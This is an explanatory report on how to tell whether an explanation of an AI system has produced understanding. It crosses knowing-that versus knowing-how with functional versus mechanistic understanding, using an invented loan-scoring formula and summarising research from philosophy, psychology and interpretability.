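# How to judge whether an explanation of an AI system has produced understanding: knowing that and knowing how, function and mechanism

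## The two distinctions and what they separate

Many banks screen loan applications with a model, a program that turns facts about an applicant into a score or a decision. Applicants, loan officers, auditors and regulators all have reasons to ask why the model gives the results it does, and a research field called explainable AI (XAI) develops ways to tell them. The explanation might be a line in a refusal letter, a chart of the facts that most affected the result, or the model's formula. A loan officer who reads one of these and says "I understand it" could be right in several senses, and a test for one sense may miss the others.

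She may mean only that the sentences made sense to her. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, list five senses of "understand" that philosophers seldom discuss at length, including grasping what an expression means and understanding how to do something, such as play the trumpet. Most of the philosophical work concerns explanatory understanding, a grasp of why or how something is the case. Khalifa and colleagues report that philosophers almost all agree that a person can have an accurate explanation and still not understand it, for example because she learned it by rote. She lacks some ability to reason with what she has memorised. Philosophers disagree about which ability matters. Some say it is the ability to build explanations and others the ability to judge them, but the most prominent view is that it is the ability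 to use an explanation to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

We can ask what the loan officer can say about the model and what she can do with it. We can also ask whether she understands what the model is for or how it works. Cognitive science has a distinction for each of these questions, and the two distinctions are easy to confuse.

### Saying and doing, purpose and mechanism

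Declarative knowledge, or knowing that, is knowledge a person can state, such as a rule, a description or the fact that Turin is in Italy. Procedural knowledge, or knowing how, is knowledge a person shows by doing something, whether or not she can put it into words. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most riders stay upright by making small corrections of the handlebars that they could not describe, and someone who has read a good description of those corrections will probably still fall off at the first attempt.

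The other distinction is between mechanistic and functional understanding, which Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld illustrate in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* with an alarm clock that beeps and a fawn born with white spots. Mechanistic understanding is a grasp of the parts, processes and immediate causes that make a thing what it is or make it do what it does. The clock beeps because a circuit between a power source and a buzzer has closed, and the fawn has spots because of its genes and its environment before birth. Functional understanding is a grasp of the function, goal or purpose of a thing or feature. The clock beeps to wake its owner, and the fawn has spots because they hide it from predators against sun-flecked ground.

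Both answers to "why does it beep?" are correct, and a person can know either one without the other. As Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out, the clock's owner can be satisfied with the functional answer without learning whether the insides are electronic or pneumatic. An electrician who found the same circuit on a bench, without its case or dial, could trace the current to the buzzer without knowing that the buzzer is meant to wake someone.

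Functional explanations cite causes, as mechanistic ones do, even though the waking comes after the beeping and cannot have caused it. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld follow the philosopher Larry Wright in treating functional explanations as compressed claims about the past. Spots hid earlier fawns, which survived and bred, and that is part of why this fawn has spots. When a goal explains a human action, it stands in for the beliefs and desires that came before the act. Something similar presumably holds for artefacts, which exist because a designer wanted a certain effect. A functional explanation leaves open the details of the process. This is why Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue with some confidence that the two forms of understanding have different objects, but only tentatively that they differ in kind.

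### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Consider an invented bank whose model computes a score S by the rule

S = 3I − 2D − 4M

where I is the applicant's income and D the applicant's debt, both in tens of thousands, and M is the number of missed payments. The model approves the loan if S is at least 5 and refuses it otherwise. An applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 20,000 and one missed payment scores 12 − 4 − 4 = 4, which is a refusal. With no missed payment the same applicant scores 8, and the model approves.

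Few systems now called AI are nearly as simple as the loan model, which has three weights and a pass mark. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes neural networks whose behaviour arises from millions or even billions of numbers set by an automated training process. Anyone with a pencil can check whether a statement about the loan model is true, which is seldom possible with a neural network.

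Understanding this model mechanistically means grasping its inputs, its weights, the addition and the comparison with 5. The immediate cause of the refusal above is that the sum fell one point short. Understanding the model functionally means grasping what the bank wants from it, which is to lend to people who are likely to repay and turn the others away. Nobody could infer that purpose from the formula alone. Another bank might use the same sum to choose which customers get a credit-card mailing, and the first bank might replace the sum with a neural network next year and keep the same purpose.

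Since a person can either state or use what she knows, and what she knows can concern either purpose or mechanism, the two distinctions cross:

| | Functional: what the model is for | Mechanistic: how the model works |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative: what the person can state | Stating the model's purpose | Stating its rule |
| Procedural: what the person can do | Judging whether the model suits a new use | Finding the smallest change that reverses a refusal |

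This report crosses the two distinctions to sort the ways in which "I understand it" can be true. Neither Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's distinction nor the older one between knowing that and knowing how depends on this crossing.

In the top row, a loan officer who says "it picks out people who will probably pay us back" has stated the purpose, and one who writes down the formula and the pass mark has stated the rule. Either might be reciting from memory, which is what worried the philosophers.

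As an example of the lower left cell, suppose a manager proposes using the score to decide which customers should get free debt advice, with the lowest scorers first. An officer who understands the score's purpose can object before doing any arithmetic, because the bank built the score to sort people by how likely they are to repay, and advice ought to go to those who need it. The arithmetic also supports her objection. A customer with an income of 100,000, debts of 80,000 and no missed payments scores 30 − 16 = 14, far above the pass mark, and would come near the end of the queue despite owing most of a year's income.

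The lower right cell calls for using the rule. The refused applicant with a score of 4 needs one more point. Each additional 10,000 of income adds three points, so a little over 3,333 more would be enough. Each 10,000 of debt repaid adds two, so paying off 5,000 would also be enough. One fewer missed payment would add four points, but the applicant can't change past payments. The rise in income is the smallest change in money, but repaying the debt may well take less effort if the applicant has savings and no prospect of a better-paid job. An officer could recite the formula without being able to work this out or notice that the "smallest" change depends on whether one measures money or effort.

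The cells overlap. The officer who objected to the debt-advice plan used the rule to confirm her objection, and most people would find the smallest change by recalling the formula and calculating. Conversely, an officer who has handled several hundred applications may be able to tell which ones the model will refuse, and what would change the result, without having seen the formula or being able to reconstruct it. She has procedural knowledge of the mechanism, or at least of how it responds, and a written question about the rule would not reveal it.

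### Where the distinctions come from

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made knowing how and knowing that a central topic of analytic philosophy in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he argued that knowing how does not reduce to knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, which cites Cohen and Squire (1980) and Anderson (1983), psychologists and neuroscientists then used his distinction to discuss their own findings. The contrast between purpose and mechanism is far older. Lombrozo's *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (2010) traces it to Aristotle, who separated the efficient cause of a thing (for a piano, the process of its manufacture) from its final cause (the making of music). She then follows the contrast through the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Frank Keil to her own terms, "mechanistic" and "teleological". By "teleological" she means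 what she and Wilkenfeld call "functional".

The terms in these traditions do not correspond exactly. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes knowing how and knowing that only as overlapping with the procedural and the declarative. Memory researchers often reserve "procedural" for memory that shows in performance and does not depend on conscious recall. An officer who works out the smallest change on paper consciously recalls the formula, so her success is not procedural in that narrow sense. It is still procedural under the broad definition given above, because she shows what she knows by using it.

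Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three stances, or strategies for predicting and explaining what a thing will do. He imagines a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. In the physical stance, she would apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state and trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits. This would work in principle but would be hopelessly laborious, and people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that nothing will happen because the machine is not plugged in. In the design stance, she would assume that every part does its job, whatever it is made of, and work out the move by following the program's instructions. In the intentional stance, she would also assume that the design is good, credit the computer with goals and information, and ask what the most rational move would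 be. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for the first two strategies to be practical. He regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic, since the same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when she redesigns it and the physical stance when she repairs it.

Keil brought a similar idea into psychology. He used the term "mode of construal" for a way of interpreting a thing, for example by its purpose or by its parts, that determines which explanations come to mind. He proposed that even young children have several, including a physical and a teleological mode. Later, in *Explanation and Understanding*, Keil (2006) sorted explanations by causal pattern and subject matter as well as stance.

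Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld liken a mode of construal to a template that determines which of her beliefs about physics, biology or other people a person will consult when she makes a prediction or explanation. Applying the template produces a mental representation of what depends on what. That representation, rather than the mode of construal itself, can amount to understanding, or at least to part of it. Someone who construes the loan model by its purpose will draw on what she knows of lending and default, while someone who construes it by its parts will draw on arithmetic. An explanation can nudge a person towards either construal before she has learned anything specific about the model.

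Lombrozo pairs mechanistic explanation with Dennett's physical stance and teleological explanation with his design stance. The pairing works well enough for clocks and fawns but not for software, as the loan model shows. Calculating S from the rule means following the program's instructions, which Dennett counts as a use of the design stance; the physical stance would require tracing voltages through the bank's server. Yet the rule sets out the parts and the process by which the model reaches its decision, so on Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's definition a grasp of it is mechanistic. The classifications differ because Dennett's design stance covers a system's internal organisation at any level of detail, from strategy-generators down to transistors, as long as one assumes that each part performs its function. Psychologists have perhaps paid too little attention to such differences. *Reasons Things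 Happen for a Reason*, a theoretical article on why people explain by purpose, complains that psychological research has long alluded to Dennett's theory without fully engaging with the three stances. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's definitions are more useful for judging explanations of AI, and under them knowledge of the rule counts as mechanistic.

### Two terms that change meaning between fields

Of the two terms, "functional" is easier to misread because it has two meanings. This report follows Lombrozo in using it to refer to purpose. Research on mental models, the internal pictures of a system that people use to predict and control it, uses the word differently. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues say that a person with a functional mental model knows how to use a device but not how it works in detail, while a structural mental model also covers how and why it works.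 In their experiment with a music recommender, every participant had a 15-minute tutorial on tasks such as creating a station and stopping playback, which was meant to give them a functional model. Half of them had another 15 minutes on how the program worked behind the scenes, including how it determined that two artists were similar, which was meant to add a structural model. A bank clerk who can enter an application and print the decision has a functional model of the loan program in this sense, even if she doesn't know what the score is for.

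Kästner and Crook use "functional understanding" in yet another sense, for a grasp of how a trained AI system works as a whole. It involves understanding what they call functional organisation, the organised activities of the components that matter to the system's behaviour. Those components might be single artificial neurons, circuits of many neurons, or patterns spread across the network. They argue that safety requires this kind of understanding, most of which Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld would call mechanistic. A report that users "gained a functional understanding" of the loan model could therefore mean that they know why the bank wants it, that they can operate it, or that they know how income, debt and missed payments combine to produce a decision. Readers can tell which is meant only from the surrounding text or, better, from the test the researchers used.

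"Mechanistic interpretability" is the name of a research programme, though it sounds like a property of an explanation or a state that a reader reaches. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) characterises it by the search for explanations of the mechanisms by which a model works, and groups it with work on explanations for theorists rather than non-specialists. Kästner and Crook compare it to the life sciences, where researchers divide an organism into working parts, locate them and manipulate them to see what changes. Such a programme could succeed completely with a bank's neural network without improving the loan officer's understanding, if she could not follow the technical paper that reported the findings. She can reach a mechanistic understanding of the three-term rule in a few minutes, without any research programme.

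## Deciding whether the person needs to know the purpose or the mechanism

The loan officer may not need the three-term rule, even though it is easy to learn. Whoever trains her has to decide what the explanation should teach her, and so does whoever tests her afterwards, because a question about the weights is a poor test of an officer who needed only the purpose. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld help with this decision by explaining how the two kinds of understanding differ, although they wrote about clocks, fawns and people rather than AI.

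### What depends on what

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld start from a premise that they find in nearly every philosophical account of understanding, which is that a person who understands something represents what depends on what. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, an ability or the possession of a mental model. On the simplest view, to understand why something happened is to know its causes. Some philosophers also include non-causal dependences, such as that of a whole on its parts. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld do not choose among these views, because their argument needs only the shared premise.

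A person learns about different dependences from a model's purpose and from its mechanism. An officer who knows the loan model's rule knows that the score depends on income, debt and missed payments, so she can say how it will change if an applicant's income rises by 10,000. An officer who knows the purpose knows that the model itself depends on the bank's wish to get its money back. She can therefore predict, as she could not from the formula alone, that the bank would probably drop the missed-payments term or change its weight if missed payments stopped predicting default.

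Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld conclude that mechanistic and functional understanding have importantly different objects, a claim they call the weak differentiation thesis. Their strong differentiation thesis adds that the two are different relations between mind and world, and so would differ in kind even apart from what they are about. Several obvious differences support only the weak thesis. The two kinds of understanding differ in content, but so do knowledge of mechanisms and knowledge of functions, which nobody treats as two sorts of knowing. They serve different inferences, but so do statistics and geometry. Functional understanding may also feel more satisfying, but states that feel different can both be knowledge, as when one knows that one is in danger or knows that one is safe.

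If functional and mechanistic understanding differ only in their objects, naming them separately needs a justification, because one could define a new form of understanding for any set of dependences. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld reply that goals and immediate causes, in the right circumstances, identify dependences that stay the same when background conditions change. Such dependences are useful for prediction and intervention, which would explain why philosophers and psychologists keep returning to these two forms. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld allow that other forms may deserve the same status.

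### Romeo, the iron filings and the shrimp

A purpose can stay the same while the mechanism that serves it changes. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld illustrate this with an 1890 passage in which the psychologist William James compared Romeo's attraction to Juliet with that of iron filings to a magnet. Both move in a straight line if nothing is in the way. If someone puts a card in front of the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. He will change his path to reach Juliet, but the filings follow a fixed path and may not reach the magnet. Someone who wants to predict where Romeo will be tonight therefore needs to know what he wants, and doesn't need to know how his legs move.

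Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld call functional explanations mechanism-independent, at least to some extent, and argue that leaving out the process makes them more useful. Many alarm clocks switch to a battery when the power fails, and someone who knows only what the clock is for will correctly expect it to ring with or without power from the outlet. Infants seem to reason this way too. In studies that Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld review, 12-month-olds expected an agent to keep pursuing the same goal and to take the most direct route available.

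If the bank replaces the loan model's formula with a neural network, the officer can still expect the model to approve most applicants with high incomes and no debts, because that expectation doesn't depend on the mechanism. But she can no longer tell a refused applicant that paying off 5,000 of debt will be enough, because that figure came from the old formula's weights.

In 2010, Lombrozo tested whether thinking about purposes makes people care less about the physical process behind an effect. She needed an effect that depends on something that never acts on it directly, so she used what philosophers call double prevention, in which one thing stops another from stopping a third. In one of her stories, an Australian shrimp eats three kinds of plankton, each containing a different chemical. Chemical A makes the shrimp's skin reflect ultraviolet light, chemical B neutralises A, and chemical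 C binds to B and so prevents it from neutralising A. A shrimp that has eaten all three kinds reflects the light, but it would not have done so without C, even though C does nothing to the skin.

The 192 participants were students and other people from Berkeley. Some read the shrimp story, and the rest read stories with the same structure, some of them about artefacts. Half were also told that the effect had a function. For the shrimp, reflecting the light helped to regulate its temperature, and the species had evolved to eat the foods containing A and C for that reason. Everyone then rated how appropriate it was to call each factor a cause, from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 6 (completely appropriate). Across all the stories and both groups, the factor that produced the effect, like A, averaged 5.43. The double preventer, like C, averaged 3.96, and the factor that got in the way, like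 B, averaged 1.44. Information about the function raised the ratings of the double preventer, which had no physical contact with the effect, but not those of the producer.

The effect was modest, since the producer still scored higher when both factors served a function. The shrimp story also confused its readers, who got only 53.8 per cent of the true-or-false questions about the individual shrimp right, hardly better than guessing.

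A companion experiment with 239 people tested human goals instead of biological functions and gave a clearer but uneven result. In one story, Doug orders pens through an office computer system, Eunice presses a button that would cancel the order, and Frank has already disabled cancellations. When both men did what they meant to do, participants rated Doug only 0.10 points higher than Frank as a cause of the delivery. When both wanted the pens but succeeded by a fluke, the gap was 1.08. But in a parallel story about turning on a stereo, the gap barely changed (0.60 and 0.64).

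Lombrozo suggests that functions had a weaker effect than intentions because a person with a goal can respond to an obstacle when it appears, while a part of an artefact has a design fixed in advance and cannot adapt to circumstances the designer did not foresee. In this respect the loan model is much more like the clock than like Romeo. Someone who predicts the model's behaviour from its purpose is relying on the bank to have designed it well for applicants like the one at the desk.

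### The case for a difference in kind

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld offer two arguments for the strong thesis. One is that knowing a thing's purpose gives us a standard for judging it. If we know that a clock is for waking its owner, we can ask whether it does this well. A causal process on its own provides no such standard, and here they appeal to David Hume's claim that facts about what is the case cannot settle what ought to be. Even calling a process effective assumes that somebody has decided which effect counts. Using less energy is not always better either, just as spending less is not always better for a university department that will lose part of its budget unless it spends all of it by the end of the year.

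Standards also depend on a point of view. A fawn's spots are good camouflage from the fawn's point of view, but presumably not from the mountain lion's. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld infer that mechanistic understanding only has to match the world, as a belief does, whereas functional understanding also contains something like a desire, an idea of what would be better for somebody. The person who understands need not share that desire. A refused applicant can understand what the bank wants from its model while wishing the bank wanted something else.

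The other argument is about how much a person must get right about the causes. To understand a thing's function, it may be enough to know how it could have come about, as long as some process of the right sort was at work. Mechanistic understanding seems to require an account of how the thing actually works. An officer who believes that the loan model multiplies income by debt can still understand what the model is for, but she has misunderstood how it works, even if her formula is sensible. The same problem arises when a language model gives a plausible explanation of its own answer that describes only how such an answer could arise.

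Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld call both arguments tentative. The arguments rest on intuition rather than a developed theory, and they depend on empirical claims that nobody had tested. On a simpler reading, both differences lie in what a person understands. The standard and the point of view could be part of what a person knows about the clock, and an account of how something possibly came about could be a less specific claim about its causes. The choice between purpose and mechanism doesn't depend on which reading is right. Either way, a person who has to judge whether a model is doing well needs to know its purpose, and an explanation of its mechanism has to be true of the actual model.

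### What people want from an explanation depends on the task

People appear to prefer different explanations depending on what they are about to do. In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) gave 412 online participants descriptions of 16 invented organisms and artefacts. One was the glenta, a microorganism whose light-seeking receptors make it rise to the ocean's surface by day, where it replenishes its oxygen. Participants rated explanations of why it rises, from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The mechanistic explanation cited the receptors and the functional one cited the oxygen. Others cited only the fact that it was a glenta, or were circular.

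The experimenters varied what participants expected to do next. After each rating, one group had to guess whether a hidden organism also rises to the surface, knowing only whether it had the same receptors. Another group had to make the same guess knowing only whether it needed to replenish oxygen. Every participant had the same facts about the glenta, but the average ratings differed:

| Explanation | Expecting to reason from causes | Expecting to reason from functions |
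|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 7.44 | 6.64 |
| Functional | 6.57 | 7.49 |

Much of the difference looks like a penalty for the explanation that doesn't suit the task, rather than a bonus for the one that does. Another group, who expected to reason from the kind of organism, rated mechanistic explanations 7.46 and functional ones 7.27, almost as high as the matched ratings in the table. Vasilyeva and colleagues also see evidence that the two types compete, partly because participants who rated one type highly tended to rate the other lower.

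The same pattern appeared when 496 people played a museum assistant who had to find out either what produces a feature or what it is for. It was weaker in a third experiment, in which a guessing game taught 246 participants that either causes or functions were the better clues. Mechanistic explanations received an average rating of 7.97 after causes had proved useful and 6.78 after functions had. Ratings of functional explanations were not reliably higher after functions had proved useful. Drawing attention to one type of feature without making it useful had no effect on the ratings, although the statistical difference between the effects of usefulness and attention was marginal.

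Vasilyeva and colleagues describe the effects as small, which they expected because people bring fairly stable preferences to any explanation. The ratings also record how good an explanation seemed, and a participant could give a 9 to one she could not use. So these experiments give a bank some reason to ask people what they intend to do before explaining anything, but they do not show that people can tell which explanation they need.

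### A rule for choosing, and three people to try it on

One possible rule is that a person needs to know only a system's purpose if she uses it in ordinary conditions and it works as its designers intended. She needs to know the mechanism if the system develops a fault, if conditions differ from those the designers had in mind, or if she has to repair it. For example, the owner of an alarm clock doesn't need to know about its circuit until the alarm fails to ring. Mechanism independence supports the rule, because a prediction from purpose holds across different mechanisms only as long as the mechanism in use does the job. Dennett's observation that people mostly save the physical stance for breakdowns also supports it. But none of the experiments above tested the rule or involved AI.

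On most days, knowing the model's purpose is enough for the loan officer. She takes applications, passes on decisions and tells customers roughly what the bank is looking for. Then a colleague enters the refused applicant's income in thousands instead of tens of thousands. The model now computes 120 − 4 − 4 = 112 instead of 12 − 4 − 4 = 4, and approves the loan.

An officer who knows what the score is for can tell that 112 is a mistake, because a customer with a modest income and a missed payment should not look like the safest borrower in the city. To find out what went wrong, she needs the rule, or a colleague who knows it, to lead her to the income field. Detecting and tracing a fault therefore requires understanding both the score's purpose and its mechanism.

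The refused applicant is a harder case for the rule, because she needs more than the purpose even though the model is working as designed and her circumstances are ordinary. From "we lend to people who are likely to repay" she can learn why the bank asked about her debts, but not how to get a different answer. It would help her much more to hear that paying off 5,000 would raise her score to the pass mark. Researchers in explainable AI call this a counterfactual explanation, and Kästner and Crook count work on such explanations among the field's successes. If the bank has recorded the missed payment in error, it would be useful to tell her instead that she would have scored 8 without it.

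These statements describe small pieces of the mechanism. They give an immediate cause of the refusal and a change that would remove it, but not the weights or the addition. She could act on them just as well if the bank used a neural network, as long as they were true of that network.

So the rule should have started from what the person has to do, not from the condition of the system. Knowing the purpose is enough for someone who relies on a model's results or has to decide whether it suits a new use. Someone who wants to change a result needs to know what that result depends on, in as much detail as the change requires. Someone who has to find the cause of a fault or predict results in untested conditions needs to know more.

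The auditor has to make predictions of that last sort. Suppose she wants to know whether the model could ever approve somebody who habitually fails to pay. The rule shows that each missed payment subtracts four points and that a little over 13,333 of extra income offsets them. An applicant with an income of 200,000, no debts and 13 missed payments would score 60 − 52 = 8, and the model would approve the loan. If no such person has ever applied, she could have read every past decision without discovering this. Whether this is a defect depends on the model's purpose, but it probably is one, since a person who can afford to pay and repeatedly doesn't is a bad risk. Unlike the applicant, the auditor needs the whole rule, because she does not know in advance which part of it will cause a problem.

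### How much of the mechanism safety requires

The auditor can write the whole mechanism, three weights and a pass mark, on one line. Kästner and Crook argue that, for safety, somebody needs comparable knowledge of neural networks. They describe most explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers match a particular method to a particular person and situation. For example, a method called LIME builds a simple approximation to a complicated classifier to show which features mattered most to a given result. Kästner and Crook value such methods and do not want to replace them, but they argue that people cannot work out how a system will behave on new inputs from a collection of explanations of single decisions. Testing cannot settle this either, because there are usually far too many possible inputs to try.

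They conclude that high-stakes uses call for general knowledge of how the parts of the trained system work together to produce its behaviour. They also cite Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act in support, under which people overseeing a high-risk system should understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and be able to intervene. But the article supports their case less than they suggest, because an overseer might learn a system's limitations from a thorough record of where it fails, without knowing why.

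Kästner and Crook's best example is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. A method that highlights the label as the important part of the image would be correct, but it would not explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to images and to written text. Knowing about these neurons makes the mistake easy to explain and lets one predict similar mistakes with other labels and objects. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a system with such a weakness scanning for weapons at an airport.

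The CLIP example shows that part of a system's mechanism can explain a whole class of failures. It is weaker evidence that safety requires knowing how the whole system works, since the researchers explained the mislabelled apple without a complete account of CLIP.

Kästner and Crook cite Chris Olah and colleagues' study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as evidence that larger accounts are possible. Olah's team found a group of connected neurons, spread over five early layers, that detects curves. The group has more than 50,000 parameters, which are numbers set during training, but the team could describe what it does in a few sentences. Neurons sensitive to simple edge-like patterns feed others that detect lines, and these feed neurons that detect curves. One member of the team then built a curve detector by hand, setting the weights according to this description, and it responded to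 images much as the trained one did. A wrong description would have been unlikely to pass that test, so this is strong evidence that the team understood how the group works. The description covers only curve detection, an early step in recognising anything, and Kästner and Crook offer it as a proof of principle.

One objection is that large networks are too big for this treatment. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, enough for three and a half million circuits the size of the curve detector. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to study the parameters one at a time, because the same patterns recur in many places and software may be able to do some of the work. They also argue that an explanation need not go down to the parameters to be useful, and that a fairly abstract description may sometimes be enough.

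Other critics point to neuroscience, which still lacks a comprehensive account of the brain after decades of effort. Kästner and Crook answer that artificial networks are easier to study, because researchers know every connection weight and can run any experiment they like with complete precision. They accept that the relevant parts may be spread across many neurons and that describing them may require new concepts. Another worry is that companies will build new systems faster than anyone can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook hope that findings about one language model will carry over to others, and they add that a requirement that takes time to meet might do some good, since it would give political institutions time to react. In 2024 they described their position as cautious optimism.

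The replies make the project more plausible by making it less ambitious. Kästner and Crook seem to want a description that covers a whole system without including every detail, as a road map covers a country without showing every house. They say that no general criterion settles how much detail is sufficient, because people want different things from AI systems. This is a serious problem for safety in particular, because an auditor has no sure way of knowing beforehand which details she can do without. CLIP's weakness, for example, came from what certain neurons respond to, which is the sort of detail an abstract description might omit.

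If the bank replaces its formula with a large network, the auditor probably cannot have what she had before. She can decide which failures would do the most harm, such as approving people who habitually fail to pay, and ask for the mechanism behind those results. Where nobody can supply it, she has only tests to go on, and she should be wary of letting the bank use the network on applicants unlike those in the tests. The officer and the applicant don't need to follow this work themselves, but it matters to them. As Kästner and Crook observe, ordinary people often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply.

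## Why stating and doing have to be tested separately

Suppose the bank wants its loan officer to be able to advise refused applicants, and teaches her the rule. It could then test her by asking her to write the rule down, or by giving her ten refused applications and asking what would reverse each refusal. The first test takes less time to set and mark, but it can't replace the second, because the people who can state a rule are often not the people who can use it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about why, and the best-known experiment on the point is weaker than its reputation suggests.

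### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

Ryle was arguing against the view that a person who acts intelligently first considers a proposition about how to act and then puts it into practice. He objected that considering propositions is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly. When a refused applicant sits down at the desk, the officer might think of the weight on debt, which would help, or of the fact that Turin is in Italy, which would not. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of considering before it, choosing what to consider would need another one before that, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not consist in considering the right propositions. He thought of it as a set of dispositions, such as a tendency to do the thing well and to notice and correct mistakes.

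Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can use what they know without separately considering it. Someone who turns a doorknob to leave a room uses her knowledge that doorknobs open doors without first saying it to herself. If knowledge can guide action directly, the regress doesn't start.

They also proposed their own account, based on how sentences about knowing work. Knowing where to buy a newspaper is knowing, of some place, that you can buy one there. In the same way, they argued, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. Knowing how would then be a kind of knowing that.

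This seems to make knowing how to ride a bicycle too easy. A girl who watches her brother cycle past, and hears from a reliable adult that she could ride that way too, knows that it is a way for her to ride, but she will still fall off. Stanley and Williamson answered that she must know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means thinking of that way of riding as something to do and not only as something she has watched. They compared her to a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire but does not realise they are his own, and so does not think about the fact in a way that would make him act.

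Critics such as John Koethe replied that this explanation is circular, because it seems we can only explain what a practical mode of presentation is by saying that a person who has it knows how to do the thing. Yuri Cath gave an example in which a man learns to change a light bulb from a manual whose author meant to mislead readers, but a printing error has made the instructions correct. The man seems to know how to change a light bulb, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows that the method works, since his belief is true only by luck. If both judgements are right, knowing how cannot be a kind of knowing that. Stanley and Williamson had argued that this sort of luck undermines knowing how as well, so the example settles the matter only for people who share Cath's intuition that the man knows how.

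A person who can correctly state how to do something may still be unable to do it. Ryle's followers say that knowing the statement and having the ability are different kinds of knowledge. Stanley and Williamson say that the girl on the pavement has the knowledge in the wrong form, and they introduced practical modes of presentation to account for cases like hers. On either view, a test that requires only a correct statement would pass her even though she can't do the task.

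The two sides differ more over a person who fails a practical test. Stanley and Williamson hold that a great pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, so on their view a failed performance does not prove ignorance. An officer who gives a refused applicant the wrong figure may have misread the form or run out of time. Without taking a side in the dispute, the bank can reasonably check for such obstacles before deciding that the officer needs more training.

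### Skill without memory, and statements that turn into skill

Memory research provides experimental evidence for testing stating and doing separately. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire (1980) asked patients with amnesia to practise reading words in mirror writing. The patients improved as fast as people with normal memories and kept the skill for at least three months. Many did not remember the earlier sessions, and the patients were poor at recognising the words they had read. Cohen and Squire described what amnesia spares as knowing how and what it damages as knowing that.

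The experiment is good evidence that people can gain a skill from practice they don't remember. It is less direct evidence about rules, because healthy people can't say much about how they read mirror writing either. Still, an interviewer who relied on the patients' reports would have concluded that the training had failed.

In healthy adults, the two kinds of knowledge often begin together and separate later. The psychologist John Anderson described how this happens, and *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) applies his account to people who receive explanations of AI. A learner starts with steps she can state and must recall as she works. With practice, successive steps merge into one, which Anderson called composition. The facts she used to recall become part of the routine, so she acts on them without bringing them to mind, which he called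 proceduralization. He named the whole process compilation, after the way a computer turns a readable program into instructions it can run directly.

A new loan officer has an applicant who scored 4. She recalls that the pass mark is 5, so the applicant is one point short. She also recalls that each 10,000 of debt lowers the score by two points, and works out that paying off 5,000 would be enough. After a few hundred such cases, she sees a 4 and says "pay off 5,000". She is faster now, but she may have to think hard if the applicant asks where the figure comes from. If the bank reduces the deduction from two points to one, an applicant who is one point short will need to pay off 10,000, but the officer may go on saying 5,000 out of habit.

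A written test would therefore tend to overrate this officer in her first week and underrate her a year later. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that people learn to drive in the same way. An instructor explains the steps in words, and the learner turns them into a routine over the following years. But Anderson's account begins with something the learner can state, so it doesn't cover people who learn by trial and error and have never heard the rule.

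### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied such people. In their best-known task, a participant manages an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. On each trial she chooses how many workers to employ and then sees how much sugar the factory has made. The computer calculates the output from a formula that she never sees:

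P(new) = 2W − P(last) + N

P is the output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, and N is a random disturbance of −1, 0 or +1, each equally likely. Both P and W run from 1 to 12, and the computer replaces any result outside those limits with the nearest limit. In the usual version the factory starts with 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons, and the target is 9,000 tons. Because of the disturbance, an output within 1,000 tons of the target counts as a success.

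If the last output was 5 and the target is 9, the participant needs 2W − 5 = 9, so the right workforce is 7. In general, the right workforce is halfway between the last output and the target. After reaching 9, she might sensibly leave the workforce at 7, but the next output would then be 14 − 9 = 5. Without the random disturbance, the output would alternate between 5 and 9 forever if she kept the workforce at 7. To stay at 9, she has to raise the workforce to 9.

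Berry and Broadbent ran three experiments with tasks of this kind and gave participants a written questionnaire afterwards. Practice improved people's control of the system but not their answers, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Without instruction, talking aloud during the task improved neither, but with instruction it improved control.

That last result suggests that the instruction contained useful information that people did not use until they had to put each decision into words. It is also the most practical result for a trainer, because it suggests that an officer who has read an explanation of the loan model may do better if she works through real applications while saying what she is doing and why.

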